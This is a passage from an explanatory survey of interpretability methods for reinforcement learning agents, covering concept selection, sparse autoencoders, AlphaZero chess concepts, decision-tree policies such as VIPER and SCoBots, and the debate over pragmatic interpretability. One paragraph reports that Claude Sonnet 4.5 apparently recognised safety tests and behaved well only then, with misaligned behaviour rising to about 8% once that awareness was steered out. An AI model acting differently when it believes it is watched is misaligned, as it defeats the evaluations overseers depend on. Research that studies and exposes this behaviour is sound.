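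The guarantee is weak for larger values of $\epsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the right-hand side of the bound is 20,000 times $\epsilon$. The return in Door Key never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative there only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.00005. The bound is a good reason to look for concepts with a small $\epsilon$, but it usually won't predict performance usefully.

The algorithm, DRS, starts with a trained agent. It samples states from the agent's play, estimates their action values and searches for a set of concepts of the chosen size. It aims to minimize the total difference between states that the set can't separate. The set must also separate at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the agent acts differently, or somewhat fewer if no set can do that. The search takes under ten minutes. The researchers proved that one version of DRS finds the set with the smallest $\epsilon$,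 but their experiments used a relaxed version because it performed better, and the proof doesn't cover that version.

In each task, DRS chose a quarter of the candidates and was compared with random selection and two simple rules. When the agents received correct concept values, DRS beat the best alternative by 159% in CartPole, 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in the key-and-door grid and 5% in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When a network had to predict the concepts and sometimes got them wrong, DRS did well in Pong too.

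The researchers compared DRS with human choices only on a set of bird photographs, where the task is to name the species and no agent is involved. Earlier researchers had picked 112 of 312 attributes by hand. DRS picked the same 112, but so did simply taking the attributes that vary most. With only 80 attributes, these methods came within 0.6% of the manual set's performance. This is decent evidence that a computer can shorten a list of concepts, but little evidence about whether DRS matches an expert on a reinforcement learning task.

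Somebody also has to write the candidate list. For Pong, the list had 228 entries, made by dividing quantities such as the ball's position and speed into ranges. For insulin dosing, people set the thresholds by hand. *AnyBottle* (2026) avoids this in image and text tasks by taking candidates from a source such as a sparse autoencoder. The method repeatedly adds the concept that best explains the current errors. Nobody has to label examples in advance, though people may still have to work out what the selected features mean.

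### Does the effort pay?

Reducing the human effort of labelling helps only if the resulting explanation is worth having, and some prominent researchers now doubt that the most detailed explanations are. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks in near-complete detail. The team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, cites disappointing progress by the team and others. It adds that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters, which involves large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

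The team's main example is its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. The researchers spent the first half of the year trying to make the autoencoders reproduce a model's activity more accurately, and Nanda doesn't think he learned much from it. They learned more once they tested what the method could do. It was good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools such as linear probes did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

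Simple methods also worked on a problem Anthropic had with its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in certain safety tests, apparently because it detected that they were tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The Google DeepMind team now recommends choosing a concrete task to test whether an explanation is useful, trying the simplest methods first, and reviewing exploratory work after about two weeks.

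One objection is that this will discourage major discoveries. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, least of all on a ten-year horizon. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants some of it to continue, but argues that too many researchers already prefer such work because they enjoy it.

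In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the original goal of full understanding. Gao compares it to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once, whereas outside tests reveal a little at a time. Knowing why a safety method works should also help researchers predict whether it will work on future models. As evidence of progress, Gao notes that explanations are getting smaller. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen of a language model's attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result in a day.

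That day of work achieves less than it seems to, because Gao's team trained new models with unusually few connections instead of explaining existing ones. Gao thinks the method could probably be extended to existing models. A commenter objected that full understanding is impossible because a large model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network.

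Researchers also disagree about how to evaluate interpretability work. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues want to judge it by the decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that this kind of test favours whatever improves a metric, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Methods that examine a network's internals take more effort than methods that don't, yet both are judged by the same score.

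This debate is mostly about language models, and the game agents studied so far support both sides. Moving the coin took little effort and showed that the CoinRun agent didn't reliably pursue it, without any analysis of the network's internals. In Sokoban, that analysis was worth the effort because understanding the mechanism led to a repair and to a prediction that ordinary play would almost never have tested. It therefore makes sense to try changing the game first, and to analyse the network when competing explanations predict nearly the same behaviour.

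## Can machines take over the labour?

Labelling seems the easiest of these jobs to automate, since somebody has already chosen the concepts and each label is either right or wrong. Ye and colleagues tried it with GPT-4o, a language model released by OpenAI in 2024 that can also read images. Whenever their LICORICE method needed a label, they gave GPT-4o the picture and written instructions, for example to report an object's coordinates. The table again shows rewards as percentages of what an agent earned with the true concept values.

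| Task | Reward with GPT-4o's labels | Wrong concept values: GPT-4o | Wrong concept values: trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Key | 83% | 30% | 31% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 88% | 13% | 13% |
| Boxing | under 25% | 82% | 98% |
| Pong | under 25% | 87% | 73% |

The reward in CartPole was also under 25%.

In the two grid games, the agents got concepts wrong about as often as GPT-4o did. With correct labels, the Door Key agent got only 5% of its concept values wrong, so most of its 31% error rate with GPT-4o's labels came from mistakes in those labels. Asking GPT-4o for more labels helped in Door Key, but in some of the other games the rewards and errors went up and down as labels were added.

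Boxing was hard because each concept is a coordinate with 160 or 210 possible values. GPT-4o got most of these coordinates wrong, even though the researchers accepted anything within five pixels. CartPole requires knowledge of the game's physics that GPT-4o lacked, and some of Pong's concepts can't be read from a single frame. A current model would probably misread fewer positions than one from 2024, but it would still need several frames to work out how fast a ball is moving.

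### Finding concepts without labels

A machine that labels concepts still needs a list of them. Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove that need. Researchers record the activity $h$ of one layer of the agent's network, then train a second network to rewrite it as a list of features $z$ and to rebuild the original from that list:

$$z = E(h), \qquad \hat h = D(z), \qquad z \ge 0$$

The list is usually much longer than $h$, but training pushes most of its entries to zero by minimising

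$$L = \lVert \hat h - h \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second adds up the activity of all the features, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this sum.

Suppose a layer has two numbers, and the network uses them to represent three concepts, in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activity (0.71, 0.71) could mean that the third concept is present, or that the first two are both partly present. An autoencoder with a feature for each concept can rebuild the activity either way. Using the third feature adds 1 to the sum in the second term, while using the other two adds 1.42, so training favours the single feature. If the first two concepts were both present, the autoencoder would wrongly use the third feature. The method relies on concepts being rare enough that few occur together.

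*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent sees a board of nine objects and sorts them into four buckets. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts each shape, and the agent learns only whether the game accepted each move. Every episode uses one of two rules. Each shape goes in a different bucket under each rule, so a single move reveals which rule applies. The trained agent tends to start with the same rule each time and to switch if the game rejects its first move.

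The researchers looked for features that matched the shape or the bucket the agent was choosing. For each of these eight concepts, they collected every feature that, when active, coincided with the concept on at least 80% of decisions. Together, these features covered every decision involving a given bucket and about 79% of those involving a given shape. But combining the features also combined their false positives, so when any feature in a bucket's group was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time.

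Some individual features were easier to interpret. One was active when the agent opened an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1. That move is correct under only one of the rules, and it succeeded about half the time, so the feature seems to mark when the agent is testing that rule.

This is a modest success on a task built to have a clear answer. The chosen shape and bucket are parts of the agent's action, and Tan and colleagues had added a third loss term that trained the autoencoder to predict the agent's action scores. They therefore partly recovered information they had trained it to keep. Showing that the agent uses these features would require an intervention. The method can also fail outright, as it did on the Heist agent, which reuses the same channels for all its targets.

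### Giving the features a meaning

An autoencoder's features are numbers in a list, and somebody still has to work out what they mean. People also have to interpret the clusters that Zhang and colleagues built into their agents. During training, a small network reduces each game state to a point on a plane, and the state joins the cluster with the nearest centre. This requires no labelled states, but the researchers wrote each cluster's description themselves after looking at its clips and average image. The agent's policy also receives the cluster's number as an input, so an ordinary agent, which lacks that input, might organise its states differently.

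A computer can assemble the descriptions if people supply the parts. For an agent that plays blackjack, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025), in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote 33 basic concepts: one for each total the player can hold, one for each card the dealer can show, and two for whether the player has a usable ace. A search program then joined these with "and", "or" and "not" to find the formula that best fits each neuron. If $A$ is the set of states in which the neuron is active and $C$ is the set in which the formula is true, the fit is

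$$J = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

If each set had 100 states and they shared 80, the fit would be 80/120, or 0.67. The program keeps the ten best formulas at each step and stops when they are five concepts long.

One neuron fitted the formula "the player's total is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21" with a score of 0.92. Its connections favour sticking over taking another card, which is sensible with a high total. To test this reading, Jiang and colleagues changed the player's total from 20 to 14. The neuron became inactive, and the agent switched from sticking to taking a card.

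That test is weaker than it looks, because the new total affects the whole network. Any competent blackjack player sticks on 20 and takes a card on 14, whatever this neuron does. A better test would keep the cards the same and change only the neuron.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) did intervene inside the network in *Escaping Local Views*. They trained teams of agents to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent's network has 16 concept slots, and training determines what goes into them. After training, a program measured how strongly each slot affected the reconstruction of each part of the agent's observation, such as a particular enemy. It then assigned each part its own slot, which labelled 11 of the 16 slots.

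On a map with three agents against five enemies, the team won every test game. The researchers then fixed one slot at a time at "absent" or "present" for the whole game, and played ten games with each setting. The table shows 7 of the 11 slots.

| Slot's label | Games won: forced to "absent" | Games won: forced to "present" |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| Agent's own state | 0% | 60% |
| Movement direction | 10% | 70% |
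| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Teammate 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

With ten games per setting, a fall from 100% to 90% could easily be chance, but a fall to 0% could not. The team clearly depends on some of these slots.

The labels may still be wrong, because the matching procedure gives every part of the observation a slot even when the best available fit is poor. The five enemies are also units of the same type, yet the agents lost every game when the slot for enemy 3 was switched off and only three in ten when the slot for enemy 5 was. If the label "enemy 3" is right, switching off that slot should mainly change how the agents react to that enemy, and a win rate can't show whether it does. The evidence for the "enemy 1" label is better, although it comes from a single game. That slot was more active when the enemy was close, and its activity dropped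 sharply when the enemy died.

### Language models as explainers

Language models can write the descriptions without a list of basic concepts or a fixed set of categories. Researchers developed the usual procedure for explaining other language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used a version with four steps:

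1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record where each feature is active.
2. Show a language model the passages in which a feature is most active, and ask what they have in common.
3. Take further passages and mark some words in each. In some passages, mark words on which the feature was active, and in others, mark words on which it was not.
4. Give a language model the explanation and ask which passages have the right words marked. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

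For a game-playing agent, recorded states would replace the passages. The procedure needs no human readers, so researchers can run it on thousands of features.

Heap and colleagues asked whether a good score means that a feature reflects something the network learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, even though a network with random weights hasn't learned anything and its features should score much worse. The scores fell to about the level of guessing only in a control where the researchers replaced the input with fresh noise for every word.

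This is probably because many features respond to a single word. Even a random network turns the word "the" into roughly the same pattern whenever it appears, and an autoencoder can pick out that pattern. The explanation "the word 'the'" is then correct and scores very well, but it describes the text and gives almost no information about what the network does with it.

Heap and colleagues themselves raise one reply, that a random network still performs a simple computation and the autoencoder may be describing it accurately. On this view, the score does measure how well an explanation predicts a feature's activity, but it is not evidence of learning.

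Other evidence suggests that the problem depends on the network. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that the scores did distinguish trained single-layer language models from random ones, and Heap and colleagues found a clearer gap in their smaller models. The most relevant result for game agents comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess network than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because words with specific meanings are rare, which gives an autoencoder an easy pattern to find even in an untrained network. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, aren't necessarily rare.

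Heap and colleagues also found a difference between trained and random models that the usual scores missed. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. This spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, as it should if later features are more abstract, but not in random ones. They recommend measuring the spread and always running the same analysis on a randomised network for comparison. For a game agent, that comparison would take computing time but no human labour.

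### Chess concepts without names

A description in words can only use concepts that people already have, and a strong agent may rely on others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50% to 65% from deeper ones. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. Another possible explanation is that those layers drop information they no longer need for choosing a move.

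Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such unfamiliar concepts and teach them to people. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers looked for concepts in four steps:

1. **Find positions that need late learning.** Collect positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves.
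2. **Compare good and bad plans.** In each position, take the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and some worse lines that it considered. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^-$ its activity after $t$ moves of a worse one. Then find the list of weights $v$ that solves

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{for all } t$$

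3. **Teach the concept to another network.** Find other positions that meet the same condition, and train an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero on some of them. Keep the concept if the checkpoint then picks AlphaZero's move more often in the rest.
4. **Check that the concept is new.** Keep it only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games reproduce $v$ better than patterns from human games do.

The weights $v$ stand for something that the chosen plan has more of than the alternatives at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. (A list of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version also has to require some gap between the two sides.)

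The third step removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive. The third step used a good comparison, because the researchers also trained the checkpoint on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four. They first solved puzzles based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

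| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but 13 whole-number changes split in this way can't have a standard error below about 0.3. So the gain is probably less certain than the published figure implies.

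A bigger problem is that no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, though the network had. The players may have learned the specific concepts or just to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept that such priming could explain part of the gain, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier than the first, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random.

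Two puzzles for the same concept give some idea of what the grandmasters had to learn. In one, the player moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, and planned to retreat it to that square afterwards. The pawn move exposed the opponent's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The other puzzle involves a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. The researchers describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position, but admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

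People may therefore be able to learn some of an agent's knowledge from examples before anyone can put it into words. This is more useful to a chess player than to someone who has to approve an agent for deployment, who needs a testable claim about the agent.

### What people still have to do

Bulk labelling is the work machines are most likely to take over. Ye and colleagues measured GPT-4o's accuracy on 50 observations per game. At ten seconds per concept, a person could check 50 Door Key states in 100 minutes, a sixth of the time needed to label all 300. A sample of 50 is small but enough to tell an error rate of 30% from one of 5%. Someone has to do this check, because the reward alone won't reveal the errors.

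If machines find the concepts, people don't have to list them, but they may have far more to check. The autoencoder for the Game of Hidden Rules has more than 8,700 features, although the agent's task has only two rules. Reading through the features at one minute each would take about 145 hours. Language models can draft explanations for thousands of features, but a wrong explanation can still be fluent, so people would need to check a sample against the agent's behaviour.

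Computers can do much of that checking too. The StarCraft interventions took 220 games, with nobody needed to watch, and testing chess concepts on an earlier AlphaZero checkpoint screened out most of the useless ones before any grandmaster saw a puzzle. People still had to design these tests and decide which results would count against a label. Checking also takes more skill as the concepts become less familiar. Almost anyone can confirm that a door is open, but Schut and colleagues needed some of the best chess players in the world, who each had to work through 36 to 48 difficult positions.

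## Would it be easier to build agents that are readable from the start?

Explaining a trained network takes so much work that it may be better to train an agent whose decisions people can read. Rudin distrusts explanations of black boxes when the stakes are high, and argues that readable models needn't perform worse. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to read their models helped more, because it revealed problems in the data that they could then fix. Another of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but on data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate.

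In these examples, every column of the data already means something, and Rudin's claim about performance is strongest for data like that. A game agent usually starts from pixels, and its actions affect what it sees next. Rudin also accepts that readable models take more expertise to build, and that finding the best short list of rules can be very hard computationally. In reinforcement learning, a good readable policy may not exist. Rudin and colleagues wanted a simple way for researchers to check whether one exists before searching for it.

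*There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022), which Rudin co-wrote, proves that mazes have an optimal policy that fits in a shallow decision tree. For most other tasks, researchers have had to build readable agents and test how well they perform.

### Copying a network into a tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the ball above the paddle?", in which every branch ends in an action. Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many tiny adjustments. This works for a network's weights but not for a tree, because changing one test can send the agent down a different branch. Researchers can get around this by training a network first and then fitting a tree that imitates it, which they call policy distillation.

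The standard method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It has five steps:

1. Let the trained network play, and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Give each state a weight, and draw a training set in which states with high weights appear more often.
3. Fit a tree to that set with a standard algorithm.
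4. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. Add these examples to the data and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

Step 4 is needed because a small mistake may lead the tree into states that the network never reaches. The tree needs examples of what to do there.

The weight in step 2 is

$$w(s) = V^{\pi^*}(s) - \min_a Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)$$

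where $\pi^*$ is the network's policy. This is how much return the agent would lose by making the worst possible move and then following the network again. Suppose the ball in Pong is far away, and the value is 0.90 after the best move and 0.89 after the worst. The weight is 0.01. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst move might lower the value from 0.9 to −0.1, which gives a weight of 1. The second state would then turn up 100 times as often in the training set, so the tree is more likely to get it right.

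| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

These are the highest possible returns in the first three tasks. In Atari Pong, an older method that weighted all states equally needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score of 21. VIPER needed 769 nodes for the same score but only 127 to score 20, so the last small gain in performance can account for much of a tree's size.

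Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. In simplified Pong, where a wall replaces the opponent, they used a program that searches for a starting position from which the tree loses. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the program proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

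They also measured how far a state in Atari Pong can change before the agent picks another action. The calculation took under 3 seconds per state for the tree. For a network, it took 12 seconds to 11 minutes on four states and hadn't finished after an hour on a fifth.

### Trees and programs since VIPER

More recent methods avoid the copying step. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) point out that a tree can perform much worse than the network it was copied from, and that VIPER compensates with trees too large to read. Their method, SYMPOL, trains the tree itself with proximal policy optimization. Each test in the tree gives a definite yes or no when the agent acts, but the algorithm treats the tests as smooth when it calculates how to improve the tree. The resulting trees average about 50 nodes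 and do about as well as networks in most of the tasks tested. Although people can read the finished policy, the value function whose forecasts guided its training is still an ordinary network that they can't read.

A decision tree isn't always the most readable option. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 small copies of existing agents, using trees, linear formulas and tiny networks. They wrote each copy in plain Python and measured its running time and size. They used running time as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

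Decision trees were quick to follow, but tiny neural networks were sometimes shorter. The best compromise between performance and readability was a tiny network in a moon-landing task and a tree in Pong. None of the copies solved the submarine game Seaquest, where each state consists of 180 numbers. The study didn't have people read the policies, so it's only indirect evidence about what people find easy to read.

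Language models can now write policies as ordinary code. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a list of the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and velocities. The model wrote a Python function that picks an action, saw how a game went, and revised the function, for up to 20 games. In Pong, one version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The next version aimed for

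$$y_{\text{target}} = y_{\text{ball}} + 5\,v_{\text{ball}}$$

which is where the ball would be five time steps later, and allowed an error of 4 pixels instead of 8. The score rose from −8 to +18. Anyone who can read a little code can see what changed and why it helped, which is very rare when a network improves.

The programs beat a network trained for 20 million steps in three of six Atari games and lost in the other three. They needed fewer than 60,000 steps in most games. These scores come from the best single game in each run, so a typical game would probably score lower. Revisions also often made the program worse, with 72% of games scoring below the best so far. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to multiplayer games and reports performance competitive with standard methods.

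For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues had the language model write only a list of quantities to calculate, such as a regular rhythm for the legs. A random search then found the numbers that turn these quantities into forces at the joints. People can read each quantity, but they may struggle to use a table of fitted numbers to predict how the robot will move.

Other program-based methods limit what the program can contain, which can hurt performance. *DiPRL* (2026) warns that training may produce a readable but weaker program if the best strategy needs loops and the programming language has none. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) notes that deeper programs can perform better but are harder to understand. The study capped the depth at 4 and had ChatGPT explain an example program in words.

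### An agent that watched the wrong paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents called SCoBots, which turn the screen into an action in three stages. They start with a list of objects that gives each one's type, position, previous position, size, colour and orientation. Fixed formulas then calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and VIPER copies that network into a decision tree. In a skiing game, for example, the tree sends the skier right when the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels to the skier's right.

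The researchers trained these agents and ordinary networks on 20 million frames of each game. In the guided version, they removed concepts they considered unimportant, and in some games they added rewards.

| Game | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 |
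| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

SCoBots roughly matched or beat the networks in every game, even without guidance. But the comparison used a harder version of the games, which randomly repeats a quarter of the agent's actions. On an older version, the same kind of network scored 10,433 in Asterix and 13,297 in Kangaroo.

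The scores also don't show whether an agent did what the designers wanted. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb up and rescue her baby, but an agent can earn more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. The guided agent got extra reward for approaching the baby, and it completed the level.

Reading the tree for Pong showed that the agent chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball, so the paddle's height closely matches the ball's, with a correlation of 0.996 over 100,000 frames. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle more reliable to track.

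The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots agent and ordinary networks both dropped to the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted both paddles and the ball. The mistake is the same kind as that of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, but here the researchers found it by reading the policy before they changed the game.

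To fix the problem, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which could play both versions of Pong.

### The formal case for trees

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) made precise the idea that trees are easier to explain. They considered models that take yes-or-no features and return a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the Door Key agent should go forward. They asked how quickly the computation needed to answer questions about a decision can grow with the size of the model.

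| Question | Tree | Linear formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision? | easy | easy | hard |
| Do these features guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | easy | easy | hard |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | hard | easy | harder still |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a yes? | easy | hard | hard |

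"Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think there isn't one. "Harder still" means the question would probably stay hard even for a computer that could instantly solve problems like the hard one in the first row.

For a tree, a computer can answer the question in the first row by working back from the ends of the branches. Let $c$ be the number of features that must change to reverse the decision. It is 0 at an end with the opposite decision and infinite at an end with the same decision. At each test,

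$$c = \min\big(c_{\text{branch taken}},\; 1 + c_{\text{other branch}}\big)$$

so one pass through the tree gives the answer. (This assumes that no branch tests the same feature twice.) There's no such shortcut for networks in general, because a network can reproduce any logical formula, including ones that are famously hard to analyse. Barceló and colleagues also showed, under an unproved but standard kind of assumption, that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones.

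Trees are easier to explain than networks on all four questions, but between trees and linear formulas, neither is easier overall. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) later found that networks are also harder to explain than trees and linear formulas when the question is which changes would leave a decision the same.

These results cover the worst case and one decision at a time, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim to capture what people mean by interpretability. A tree with a million nodes counts as easy to interpret, because the theory measures how a computer's running time grows with the tree's size. The theory therefore supports VIPER's use of trees for automatic checking much better than it supports the idea that people can read them.

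### What people can actually read

At five seconds per node, reading the half-cheetah tree once would take about 13 and a half hours, and nobody would remember the start by the end. Following a single decision would take only about 13 tests if the tree were evenly balanced. Someone could therefore find out why the robot made one movement without being able to predict its behaviour in general. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues, however, that people can't do the calculations in deep VIPER trees themselves, even to explain individual actions.

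Small trees depend on people to supply the right inputs. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects from the inputs, their trees did worse in six of the nine games. Networks did clearly worse in only one, because a network can work out distances for itself. The researchers also had to decide which relations to include and, for the guided agents, which to remove. In a game like Ms. Pacman, a list of objects isn't enough, because the agent also needs to know the layout of the maze.

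These policies also need a source of information about objects. Delfosse and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues, and Kohler and colleagues all used OCAtari, a tool that provides this information for Atari games. It can read positions from the game's memory, which removes the need to label concepts but isn't possible when the input comes from a camera. Elsewhere, the object detector is often a deep network, so the readable policy depends on a black box. If the detector misidentifies a shadow as a ball, the tree will show how the agent reacted to the "ball" but not why the detector reported one.

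Delfosse and colleagues simulated a poor detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels. Agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo, but they used the small network rather than the tree. Handling detector errors may also be easier than explaining a whole agent, since people can compare a detector's output with the picture.

Prototype methods leave even more of the original network in place. They explain an action by pointing to an example situation that the network treats as similar. People used to choose the examples by hand, which takes time and knowledge of the task. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) automates this step. Its method groups recorded situations by the action the agent took and picks one real situation to represent each action. In preliminary experiments,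 it matched the performance of earlier prototype agents and stayed competitive with the original networks. However, the original network still determines which situations count as similar, and the example doesn't explain why.

The problem with a copied tree is that it may not work like the network it came from. The flaw Bastani and colleagues found in simplified Pong was in the tree but not the original network. They couldn't rule out other flaws in the network, so they had learned little from checking the tree about whether the network was safe.

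Even when a copy scores as well as the original, it may not explain how the original plays. In Atari Pong, VIPER's tree received information about the ball and its own paddle but nothing about the opponent, and it still got a perfect score. The networks that Delfosse and colleagues tested failed when the opponent disappeared. If the network behind VIPER's tree had the same weakness, the tree would have been a misleading explanation of how the network played, despite matching its score. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) brings concepts into the copying process, but any copy used to explain the original still needs to be checked for differences like this.

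Using the tree as the agent avoids this problem, though it can reduce performance, as with the half-cheetah tree, which lost 4% of return. Delfosse and colleagues used a tree as the agent in Pong, so they knew from reading it that its moves depended on the opponent's paddle. They still needed the modified game to find out how much this mattered, and whether ordinary networks had the same weakness.

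## What happens during training that the finished network does not show?

Most of the work described so far examined agents after training. A finished network is the result of a very large number of small adjustments, but it holds no record of their order. To recover that history, researchers save checkpoints during training and take the same measurements on each one.

### Probing AlphaZero at every stage

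McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) made an especially detailed study of this kind in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They trained AlphaZero's chess network for 1,000,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Each step adjusted the weights using 4,096 positions from games the program had played against itself. The part of the network they studied has 20 layers, each producing 16,384 numbers per position.

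The researchers looked for 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that judges positions using hand-written rules, including one that scores how safe the king is. They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. A computer can calculate all of these from the position, so nobody had to label positions by hand.

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint, on up to 100,000 positions from human games. AlphaZero never trained on human games, but they provided a fixed set of positions for comparing checkpoints. AlphaZero's own games change as it improves, so a probe's score on them might rise just because the positions had changed. With the same positions every time, any change in the score must come from the network.

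For concepts with a numerical value, they scored each probe on new positions by

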